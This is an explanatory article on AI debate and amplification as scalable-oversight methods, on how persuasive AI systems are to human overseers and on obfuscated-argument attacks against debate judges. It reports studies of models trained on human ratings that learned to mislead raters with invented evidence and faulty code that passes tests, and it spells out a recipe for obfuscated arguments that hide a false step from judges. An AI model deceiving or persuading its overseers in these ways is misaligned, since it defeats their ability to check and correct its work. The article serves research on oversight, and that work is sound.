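# Persuasion of the human overseer in AI debate and in bounded-input amplification

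## What does a human overseer read in debate, and what in amplification?

Debate and amplification are two proposed ways of training AI systems on questions that no human can check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In amplification, people split a hard question into easier ones, AI systems answer those, and people combine the answers. Both belong to scalable oversight, a field that studies how people can supervise systems that outperform them at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

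Training in both debate and amplification depends on a human overseer (a judge in debate, a worker in amplification) who relies on what he or she reads. An AI system that knows more than its overseer could write text that wins approval without deserving it. The two methods differ considerably in how much they expose the overseer to such text.

### Why human ratings stop working

Companies commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model then trains to get high predicted ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that once the model knows more than the raters, they may mark down a correct answer that they cannot follow or mark up a wrong answer that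 looks convincing. The second error is worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, whereas endorsing a wrong one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve wrong answers before and after models are trained on rewards that imitate human ratings. They used two small models of seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Paid raters had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and ten minutes to check a program. After training, approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points and approval of the answers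 by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward, while correctness barely changed. The raters' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the passages, with a reward built for that task, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than choosing at random between the two options.

The question-answering model learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model learned to write faulty code that still passed the few simple tests raters tend to run. The raters had limited time and the models were small, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to an expert with ample time judging a current system. But ordinary training pushed both models towards output that persuaded raters, even though nobody had set out to train a deceptive model.

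*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether a person can demonstrate or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can't perform a simulated robot's backflip, but they can judge one by watching it. On harder tasks they can do neither, because the answer is too difficult to follow or its flaw too subtle to spot. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the design of a public transit system as an example. A city could wait ten years to see how the design worked out, but training requires grades sooner. Grading by something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, gives the model an incentive to manipulate the users.

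### The debate protocol

The game that Irving and colleagues describe runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the answers and the statements and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each trains to maximise its chance of winning.

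The judge might be told to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Neither debater then has to defend a falsehood, and the two may give the same answer, though many later experiments assign the sides. The proposal rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which would make honesty the better strategy between evenly matched debaters. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it.

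The judge need not see everything the debaters see. When a question comes with a document too long to read, the debaters show the judge small parts of it. In Irving and colleagues' one experiment, two programs saw a whole handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier rather than a person, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program committed to the true label and the other to a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% if the dishonest program did not have to commit to a label in advance. The programs could not misreport a pixel, and the classifier did not read arguments, so the experiment tests the effect of selective evidence but not of persuasive prose.

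For an example in prose, suppose a company wants to know whether a 40-page supply contract (16,000 words, at 400 words a page) allows early termination. The judge is a manager with no legal training. Two AI systems have read the whole contract. One answers yes and the other no, and each gets three speeches of about 150 words. The yes side opens by quoting clause 14, which lets either party end the contract on ninety days' notice. The no side replies by quoting clause 3, which suspends clause 14 during an "initial period". The yes side answers that the initial period ended in March, when the company accepted the first delivery. The no side responds that acceptance requires a signed certificate and nobody signed one. They spend the last two speeches on whether keeping the goods for thirty days counts as acceptance, and then the manager decides.

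The overseer has read about 900 words from the debaters, less than 6% of the contract's length. Training rewarded both debaters for winning, so each chose its quotations, their order and its tone to persuade a reader like her. She could catch a forged clause by checking the quotations against the contract, but that would not reveal a relevant clause that neither debater had mentioned.

To save human time, Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates, so a human would read only the rest. The model would also learn the judge's weaknesses.

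### Amplification, HCH and distillation

Amplification assumes that a person who cannot answer a question may still know how to break it into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person splits the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how these might interact. Further splitting leads to tasks a person can do directly, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

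Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the model in training, and Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the two working together. Four processes run side by side:

1. H takes a question, writes a subquestion and gets X's answer to it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H combines what came back into an answer to the original question.
2. A helper model, H′, studies the records and learns to imitate H's part, meaning which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies.
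3. H′ and X together answer many more questions.
4. X trains to predict those answers directly, without any splitting.

Training X in this way is called distillation, because X learns to give quickly, on its own, the answers that H and X reach slowly together. At the start X answers at random, so the only correct answers are to questions that H can manage alone. X learns to answer those. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those questions too, and the process repeats with harder ones. Each round needs only one level of splitting, because X has already learned to answer the subquestions.

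The ideal behind this procedure is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), describes a man called Hugh whose question-answering machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, forming a tree of people. The tree is useful only if the questions get smaller on the way down. One commenter noted that if Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the result is an infinite chain that never does anything. People answer the questions at the bottom, called leaves, without splitting them further. Ten levels with ten subquestions per person come to about 1.1 billion people. When asked what such a tree could do with a day per person, Christiano guessed something like going from no calculus to general relativity, and added that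 most people are less optimistic.

In amplification, the worker at the top of the tree receives the question about early termination and a reference to the contract, which she does not open. She asks which clauses deal with ending the contract, what conditions they set, and whether anything elsewhere overrides them. Workers below her divide the contract further, until one of them receives clause 14, perhaps sixty words long, and is asked whether it lets a party leave when the other side is not at fault. He answers "Yes, on ninety days' notice", and never learns what the dispute is about. Another worker sees no contract text, only three short answers: clause 14 permits exit on notice, clause 3 suspends clause 14 during the initial period, and the initial period is over. She combines them and answers yes.

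No worker in the amplification tree has read forty pages or a speech. The tree can still produce a wrong answer without persuasion. For example, if no worker asks what overrides clause 14, the tree will return a confident answer that may be false.

Christiano and colleagues had documents like this in mind (their example is a hundred-page design document), but they experimented only on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program split up the questions in place of a human. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per problem, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues concede that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions. The experiments also couldn't test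 persuasion, because no person read anything.

Amplification comes in two forms, which differ in how much a worker may read. The essay *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth worker has between fifteen minutes and a day and may read as much as fits in that time, including long answers from the workers below her. She could read a good part of the contract, or all of it. A low-bandwidth worker, also said to have bounded input, may see only items from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to both the question passed down to her and the answers that come back up, and she passes on anything larger without reading it. The limits under discussion range from about ten words to a few dozen, which is less than the sixty-word clause above. Only low-bandwidth oversight is meant to protect workers from persuasion.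 If no worker ever sees enough text to contain a manipulative argument, an attacker cannot present one. High-bandwidth workers lack this protection, and one who is persuaded by such an argument can pass it on to the next.

### Amount of text and optimisation of text

The amount of text an overseer reads is separate from how strongly a person or training process has optimised that text to persuade her. The number of drafts gives a rough measure of the optimisation. A writer who produces 1,024 drafts and submits the one that test readers find most convincing has applied ten bits of selection, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, whether the drafts are slogans or treatises. A long lease that a clerk copied from a template contains a lot of text, but hardly any of it was selected for its effect on the person now reading it.

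Debate gives the overseer less to read, but the text is more strongly optimised to persuade. The manager reads 900 words instead of 16,000, and two capable systems wrote all of them to win her vote. Irving and colleagues count on brevity for some protection. They doubt that a single short sentence could talk a person into doing something dangerous, so they propose statements short enough that any such attempt would need several, which gives the other debater a chance to expose it. Speeches of 150 words are long by that standard. Recursive debate, in which the debaters narrow the dispute until the judge rules on one small subclaim, would shorten the reading further.

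Low-bandwidth amplification cuts the amount of text the overseer reads much more. How far that text is optimised to please its reader depends more on how X is trained than on the tree. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, X learned by imitation and was not rewarded for pleasing whoever read its answers. For many important applications, however, they expect to derive a reward from the amplified human and train X to maximise it. X would then be optimised for the overseer's approval, much as a debater is, but with no opponent to object. Optimised text can also come from outside. If the supplier's lawyers drafted clause 14, they chose its wording with their own client in mind, and the worker who reads the clause reads that exact wording.

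### Wrong verdicts and lost cooperation

Suppose the manager wrongly rules that the company may leave early. She may have read the six speeches carefully and wanted the right answer, but misjudged what counts as acceptance. If so, she would change her mind if someone showed her the certificate rule again. Or something in the speeches, such as a threat or an argument that she ought to sabotage the exercise, may have made her stop trying to get the answer right. In that case, showing her the rule again would not help.

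In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, where cooperating means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An attack can happen without an attacker, because in a tree with a billion workers, one of them may come across such a text by chance.

Adding judges helps against honest mistakes that occur at random. If nine independent judges each err one time in five, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. Adding judges doesn't help against a systematic error, which the same input produces in every judge, or against an attack that works on all of them. Christiano gives the example of ten copies of himself who all see the same clever argument for sabotage and all become saboteurs. Accuracy scores are also of limited use here. A judge's score of 90% on a few hundred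 test questions indicates how often she makes mistakes, but it can't rule out a rare input that would persuade her to become a saboteur.

In debate, a mistaken verdict spoils one answer and, through training, nudges the model towards whatever won the verdict. In amplification, a corrupted worker can write answers that corrupt the workers who read them. The definition of HCH allows this. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it suggested that HCH could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that many behaviours satisfy the definition unless the chain of questions eventually ends, and that someone would have to do the work of ruling out the bad ones.

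## How persuasive are AI systems to human readers today?

How much protection an overseer needs depends partly on how well AI systems persuade people. For several years the evidence was mixed. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), language models matched or beat human writers in some studies and did worse in others, and the context of each experiment explains much of the difference. In many earlier comparisons, the human persuaders had little reason to try hard. In more recent experiments, researchers have paid human persuaders to win, and for one set of experiments they recruited experts.

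### AI systems against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI system. The AI systems were commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts. They moved participants about 13 points further towards the proposal than a chat on a neutral topic did, which was a larger effect than any group of human persuaders had.

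| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI system would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they moved participants by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI systems did. Their improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual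 human persuaders exceeded the AI average.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This fading does little to protect oversight, because a judge gives her verdict within minutes of reading the arguments.

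These results support a limited version of the claim that AI persuasion is superhuman. The partners were strangers who could only type, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start a reply while waiting for their turn. An experienced negotiator, or someone the participant already trusted, might have been more persuasive.

### Message length and conversation

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) limited some of the AI systems to about 55 words per reply and made them wait about 92 seconds before sending it. Under these limits, the AI systems were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

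An AI system under these limits sent roughly 350 words in a typical conversation, compared with about 1,900 without them, but was still about 70% as persuasive. The experiment shortened and slowed the replies at the same time, so it can't separate the effect of reading less from the effect of having longer to think.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments involving 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to a model. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. These figures imply that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points.

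Low-bandwidth amplification relies on short inputs and assumes that they persuade less. Shorter text did persuade less in these experiments, but persuasion fell much more slowly than the word count. A single 200-word message, written without a chance to respond to the reader's objections, had at least 65% of the effect of a whole conversation. The limit for low-bandwidth workers, a few dozen words at most, is stricter than any in these experiments, where even AI systems limited to 55 words per reply could send the same person about six replies.

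### What makes the models persuasive

The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than rhetorical technique did. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two political campaigning strategies did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts a proposal in terms of the reader's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the reader's experiences. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The limits on length and speed in the 2026 experiments also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

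Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift, or about 3.6 bits of selection per reply. Debate deliberately applies the same kind of selection. This method added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models. The effect of a small model with eight billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another.

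Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Giving the models information about the reader's views, and in some versions age, gender and politics, made them 0.4 points more persuasive on average. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than twice as much.

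### Accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) checked 466,769 claims by the models, using a language model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

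The false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) told a large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. But readers didn't penalise the falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

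### Readers with a reason to be right

Those participants earned nothing for being right, and most of the proposals were matters of opinion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used questions with correct answers and paid quiz takers for getting them right. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them to an assigned answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. The assigned answer was chosen at random for each question, so it could be right or wrong. The setup resembles consultancy, since nobody argued for the other answer.

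Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Those working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions (78.0% when arguing for the correct answer and 62.4% for the wrong one). Claude's two results average about 69%, so quiz takers would do about as well with Claude as alone if it were equally likely to argue for the correct or the wrong answer.

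In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was about as persuasive overall as the human persuaders in the first, but better at arguing for wrong answers. When it argued for wrong answers, people's accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 75.3% for people working alone.

The quiz takers also became harder to mislead. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no measurable difference. An overseer who sometimes finds out that she was misled might become similarly cautious, but she would rarely find out on questions beyond her ability.

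The two research groups explain the models' lead differently. Liu and colleagues link Claude's advantage to words that express extreme confidence, such as "completely" and "totally", although Claude also wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence explanation on their own conversations and found that the AI systems used fewer such words than people did. The evidence that the number of claims explains the lead is stronger, because Hackenburg and colleagues directly changed the length of the replies in one experiment, although they changed the speed of the replies at the same time.

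### Training on human approval

The raters in Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment were closer to overseers, because they could see the source passage or the program and earned more for correct verdicts. To isolate the effect on wrong answers, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. For questions about passages, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

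Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the passages at all. When the three researchers repeated the training for one of the two question-answering rewards, using a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. It had stayed near 50% in the original setup. Wen and colleagues regard the missing information as part of the design, because human raters often work with limited information too.

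Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the ratings by people, and they retrained models in only one of the three setups. Their work does not challenge the finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers, but it weakens the inference that standard training generally has this effect. The original question-answering model usually could not work out the right answer, and its reward could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the main thing training could improve was how plausible the answers sounded. Someone overseeing a more capable system would also be unable to check the answer, but the system might be able to work it out.

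### From survey participants to overseers

Most of these readers faced a single persuader, with nobody to point out a false claim or a missing fact. Rhetorical manipulation may work differently in debate, where an opponent can answer it. Readers in the political experiments also weren't asked to find the truth, so a 13-point shift in agreement can't be converted into a judge's error rate. Part of that shift may reflect people learning something relevant.

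The readers were mostly online survey participants, and none of them had trained as judges. The available evidence suggests that expertise might help, but only modestly. In the first two experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), the AI systems led human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Tests in a formal debate format have so far provided little evidence about how persuasive AI systems are to human judges. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system won 85% of 20 simulated rounds against cases written by people, but an AI model picked the winners. Five debate coaches preferred the system's arguments to human ones, but they rated isolated arguments, not whole debates.

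The experiments may also understate the persuasion an overseer would face. Choosing the best of 12 drafts is mild selection compared with training a debater on one judge's verdicts over thousands of rounds. None of the experiments tested for an attack in Christiano's sense, which is a text that makes its reader stop cooperating. The most that any participant gave up at an AI system's urging was a £1 bonus.

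## Why should an opponent protect a judge from a persuasive falsehood?

Most people in the persuasion experiments faced one persuader, with nobody to contradict it. Debate adds an opponent, and its safety depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

### One flaw is enough

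In one example, two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change her mind after each statement. The debate ends when one debater has no reply that would change it again.

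The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible points and replies. But the two opponents who chose that path both wanted to win. If Alice had known a better reply, she would have used it, so the path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to disprove one. Irving and colleagues therefore wanted judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie, however convincing that debater's other points were. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study with human debaters, dropped that rule because honest people also misread things and a judge can't always tell whether someone has lied.

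If lies are easy to refute, a debater who switches to lying against a good opponent will lose more often. Honesty would then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither debater could gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the game both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The judge would still read text optimised to persuade her, but the most persuasive text would be true.

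Training may not reach such an equilibrium or stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then lose the skill of pointing out lies because they no longer use it, which lets one of them lie and win for a while.

### What the PSPACE result assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that labels a statement true or false in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system proposes solutions for the judge to check, the two can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, as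 with a sudoku.

Each further round of replies extends the range of questions that debate can answer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

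Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169, and Bob makes her say how many are below 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is claiming 74 in the upper half, where there are only 73. Bob picks the upper half, Alice has to split it again, and one of the new halves must contain the error. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers of up to 300 digits, the same procedure takes about 1,000 splits, although no computer could list all the primes in that range.

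The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The judge is therefore chosen to fit the problem and never errs on the final question. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

These assumptions leave out persuasion. An algorithm that tests whether 997 is prime will return the same result however eloquently Alice argues. The theorem shows how much more a reliable judge can decide with debate, but gives no reason to think that a human judge is reliable. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no reply that the judge will accept. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*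 (2026) notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

### An illustration with truth, skill and bias

A small model, invented here as an illustration, separates three influences on a verdict. Suppose that one debater defends the true answer and the other a false one, and that

log-odds of a correct verdict = t + (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>) + b

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means an even chance and 0.8 means odds of about 2.2 to 1. The term t is the advantage truth has under criticism, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the persuasive skills of the true and false sides, and b is the judge's bias, which is negative when she leans towards the false answer.

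The debaters' skills cancel out when they are equal, so if t = 0.8 and there is no bias, the judge is right 69% of the time whether both debaters are mediocre or both are brilliant. If the debater defending the falsehood is more skilled by 1, this falls to 45%. Irving and colleagues therefore want evenly matched debaters, which they can get by training a model against a copy of itself.

Bias does not cancel out when the debaters are equal, because it belongs to the judge. With t = 0.8 and b = −1.2, she is right only 40% of the time.

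More skill on both sides can still change the result by changing t or b. Better debaters may find flaws that weaker ones miss, which raises t. They may also learn which words and prejudices sway this judge, which increases the magnitude of b.

| Situation, with equally skilled debaters | t | b | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.8 | 0 | 69% |
| Mild bias towards the false answer | 0.8 | −0.4 | 60% |
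| The same bias, but both debaters find flaws better | 1.6 | −0.4 | 77% |
| The same flaw-finding, but the debaters' skill enlarges the bias | 0.8 | −1.2 | 40% |

Both debaters might try to influence the judge's belief bias, since the honest one gains by reducing it. Irving and colleagues expect this to help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and to hurt otherwise. The balance may differ between judges. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

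Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for belief bias. Voting doesn't remove an error that the judges share, and in the model it makes the verdict less accurate. If nine judges share a bias that leaves each right 40% of the time, but otherwise err independently, the majority is right only about 27% of the time.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has unlimited computing power, so he always knows which half contains the error. A real debater might know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. This problem appeared in debates between people, and then became the main theoretical objection to debate.

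*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. Two debaters argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, who found the physics confusing, had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because they were looking for a clear advantage for honesty, not just a statistically detectable one.

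At first the debaters wrote freely. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The researchers then made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, as in recursive debate. Dishonest debaters then exploited the ambiguity of short statements by later claiming to have meant whatever suited them.

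To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to the later arguments, so a liar must settle the details in advance or risk a contradiction. People can't be copied, so in human debates, teammates who had seen only the earlier part could take the copy's place.

Cross-examination seemed to help, but it did not solve the next problem. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call it the obfuscated argument problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument so large that both sides knew its conclusion was false and neither could find the faulty step. They give roughly this recipe:

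1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Defend each of these claims in the same way, and keep going.

A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement whose truth nobody in the debate knows. The dishonest debater asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because "A implies F" is false when A is true and true when A is false. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way, using new statements that nobody can check. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, of which 1,023 are true. An opponent who picks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

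The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. If judges trust any argument in which the opponent finds no flaw, dishonest debaters win by obfuscating, but distrusting all such arguments means rejecting many true ones.

The honest arguments in the physics debates were long enough for small doubts about each step to make the conclusion uncertain. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of these arguments, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument tree filled in. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. If 30 independent steps are each 99% certain, the conclusion is 74% certain. At 96% per step, which few people can distinguish from 99%, the conclusion is only 29% certain.

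Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust only conclusions that the debaters could check with that power. In complexity terms, the problems debate can solve shrink from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check, with a small chance of error. Experts know many things that they can't justify in this way, because their confidence comes from experience with similar cases.

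The objection applies even if the judge has no bias or other weakness and the debaters are perfectly matched, because the false answer could still win. In the model above, obfuscation reduces t. Amplification has the same problem, since a worker or model can split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer.

The evidence that obfuscation is common comes from a small group of people and one kind of question. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They were also less sure that obfuscation matters in free-form debates, where a liar has easier options. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* left to future work whether obfuscation becomes an obstacle on harder questions.

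### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by requiring Alice to write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check, given enough time. Bob reads all of it and points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the human judges only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw in an unwritten part of the argument, and Bob can find a flaw by checking the steps one by one.

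"Doubly efficient" means the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

A second version accounts for disagreement among human raters. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes one for a methodological flaw. She has to state how likely a rater is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob objects, a sample of raters judges the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

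This version requires that if every rater probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the formula in the proof gives millions of ratings for a single disputed step. The proof isn't optimized to reduce the number of ratings, so a practical version might need far fewer.

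Requiring a complete written argument is a more serious restriction. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument that a human can judge may be too long to produce even when the version the AI system uses is short. For a large computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

The protocol also takes human judgement as its standard of correctness. If most raters would accept a persuasive falsehood, a step that relies on it counts as correct, and Bob gains nothing by objecting. Brown-Cohen et al. leave open whether their results extend to judges who answer some questions incorrectly.

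### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to recursive debate but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
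4. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round. In the last round, a human judges it.

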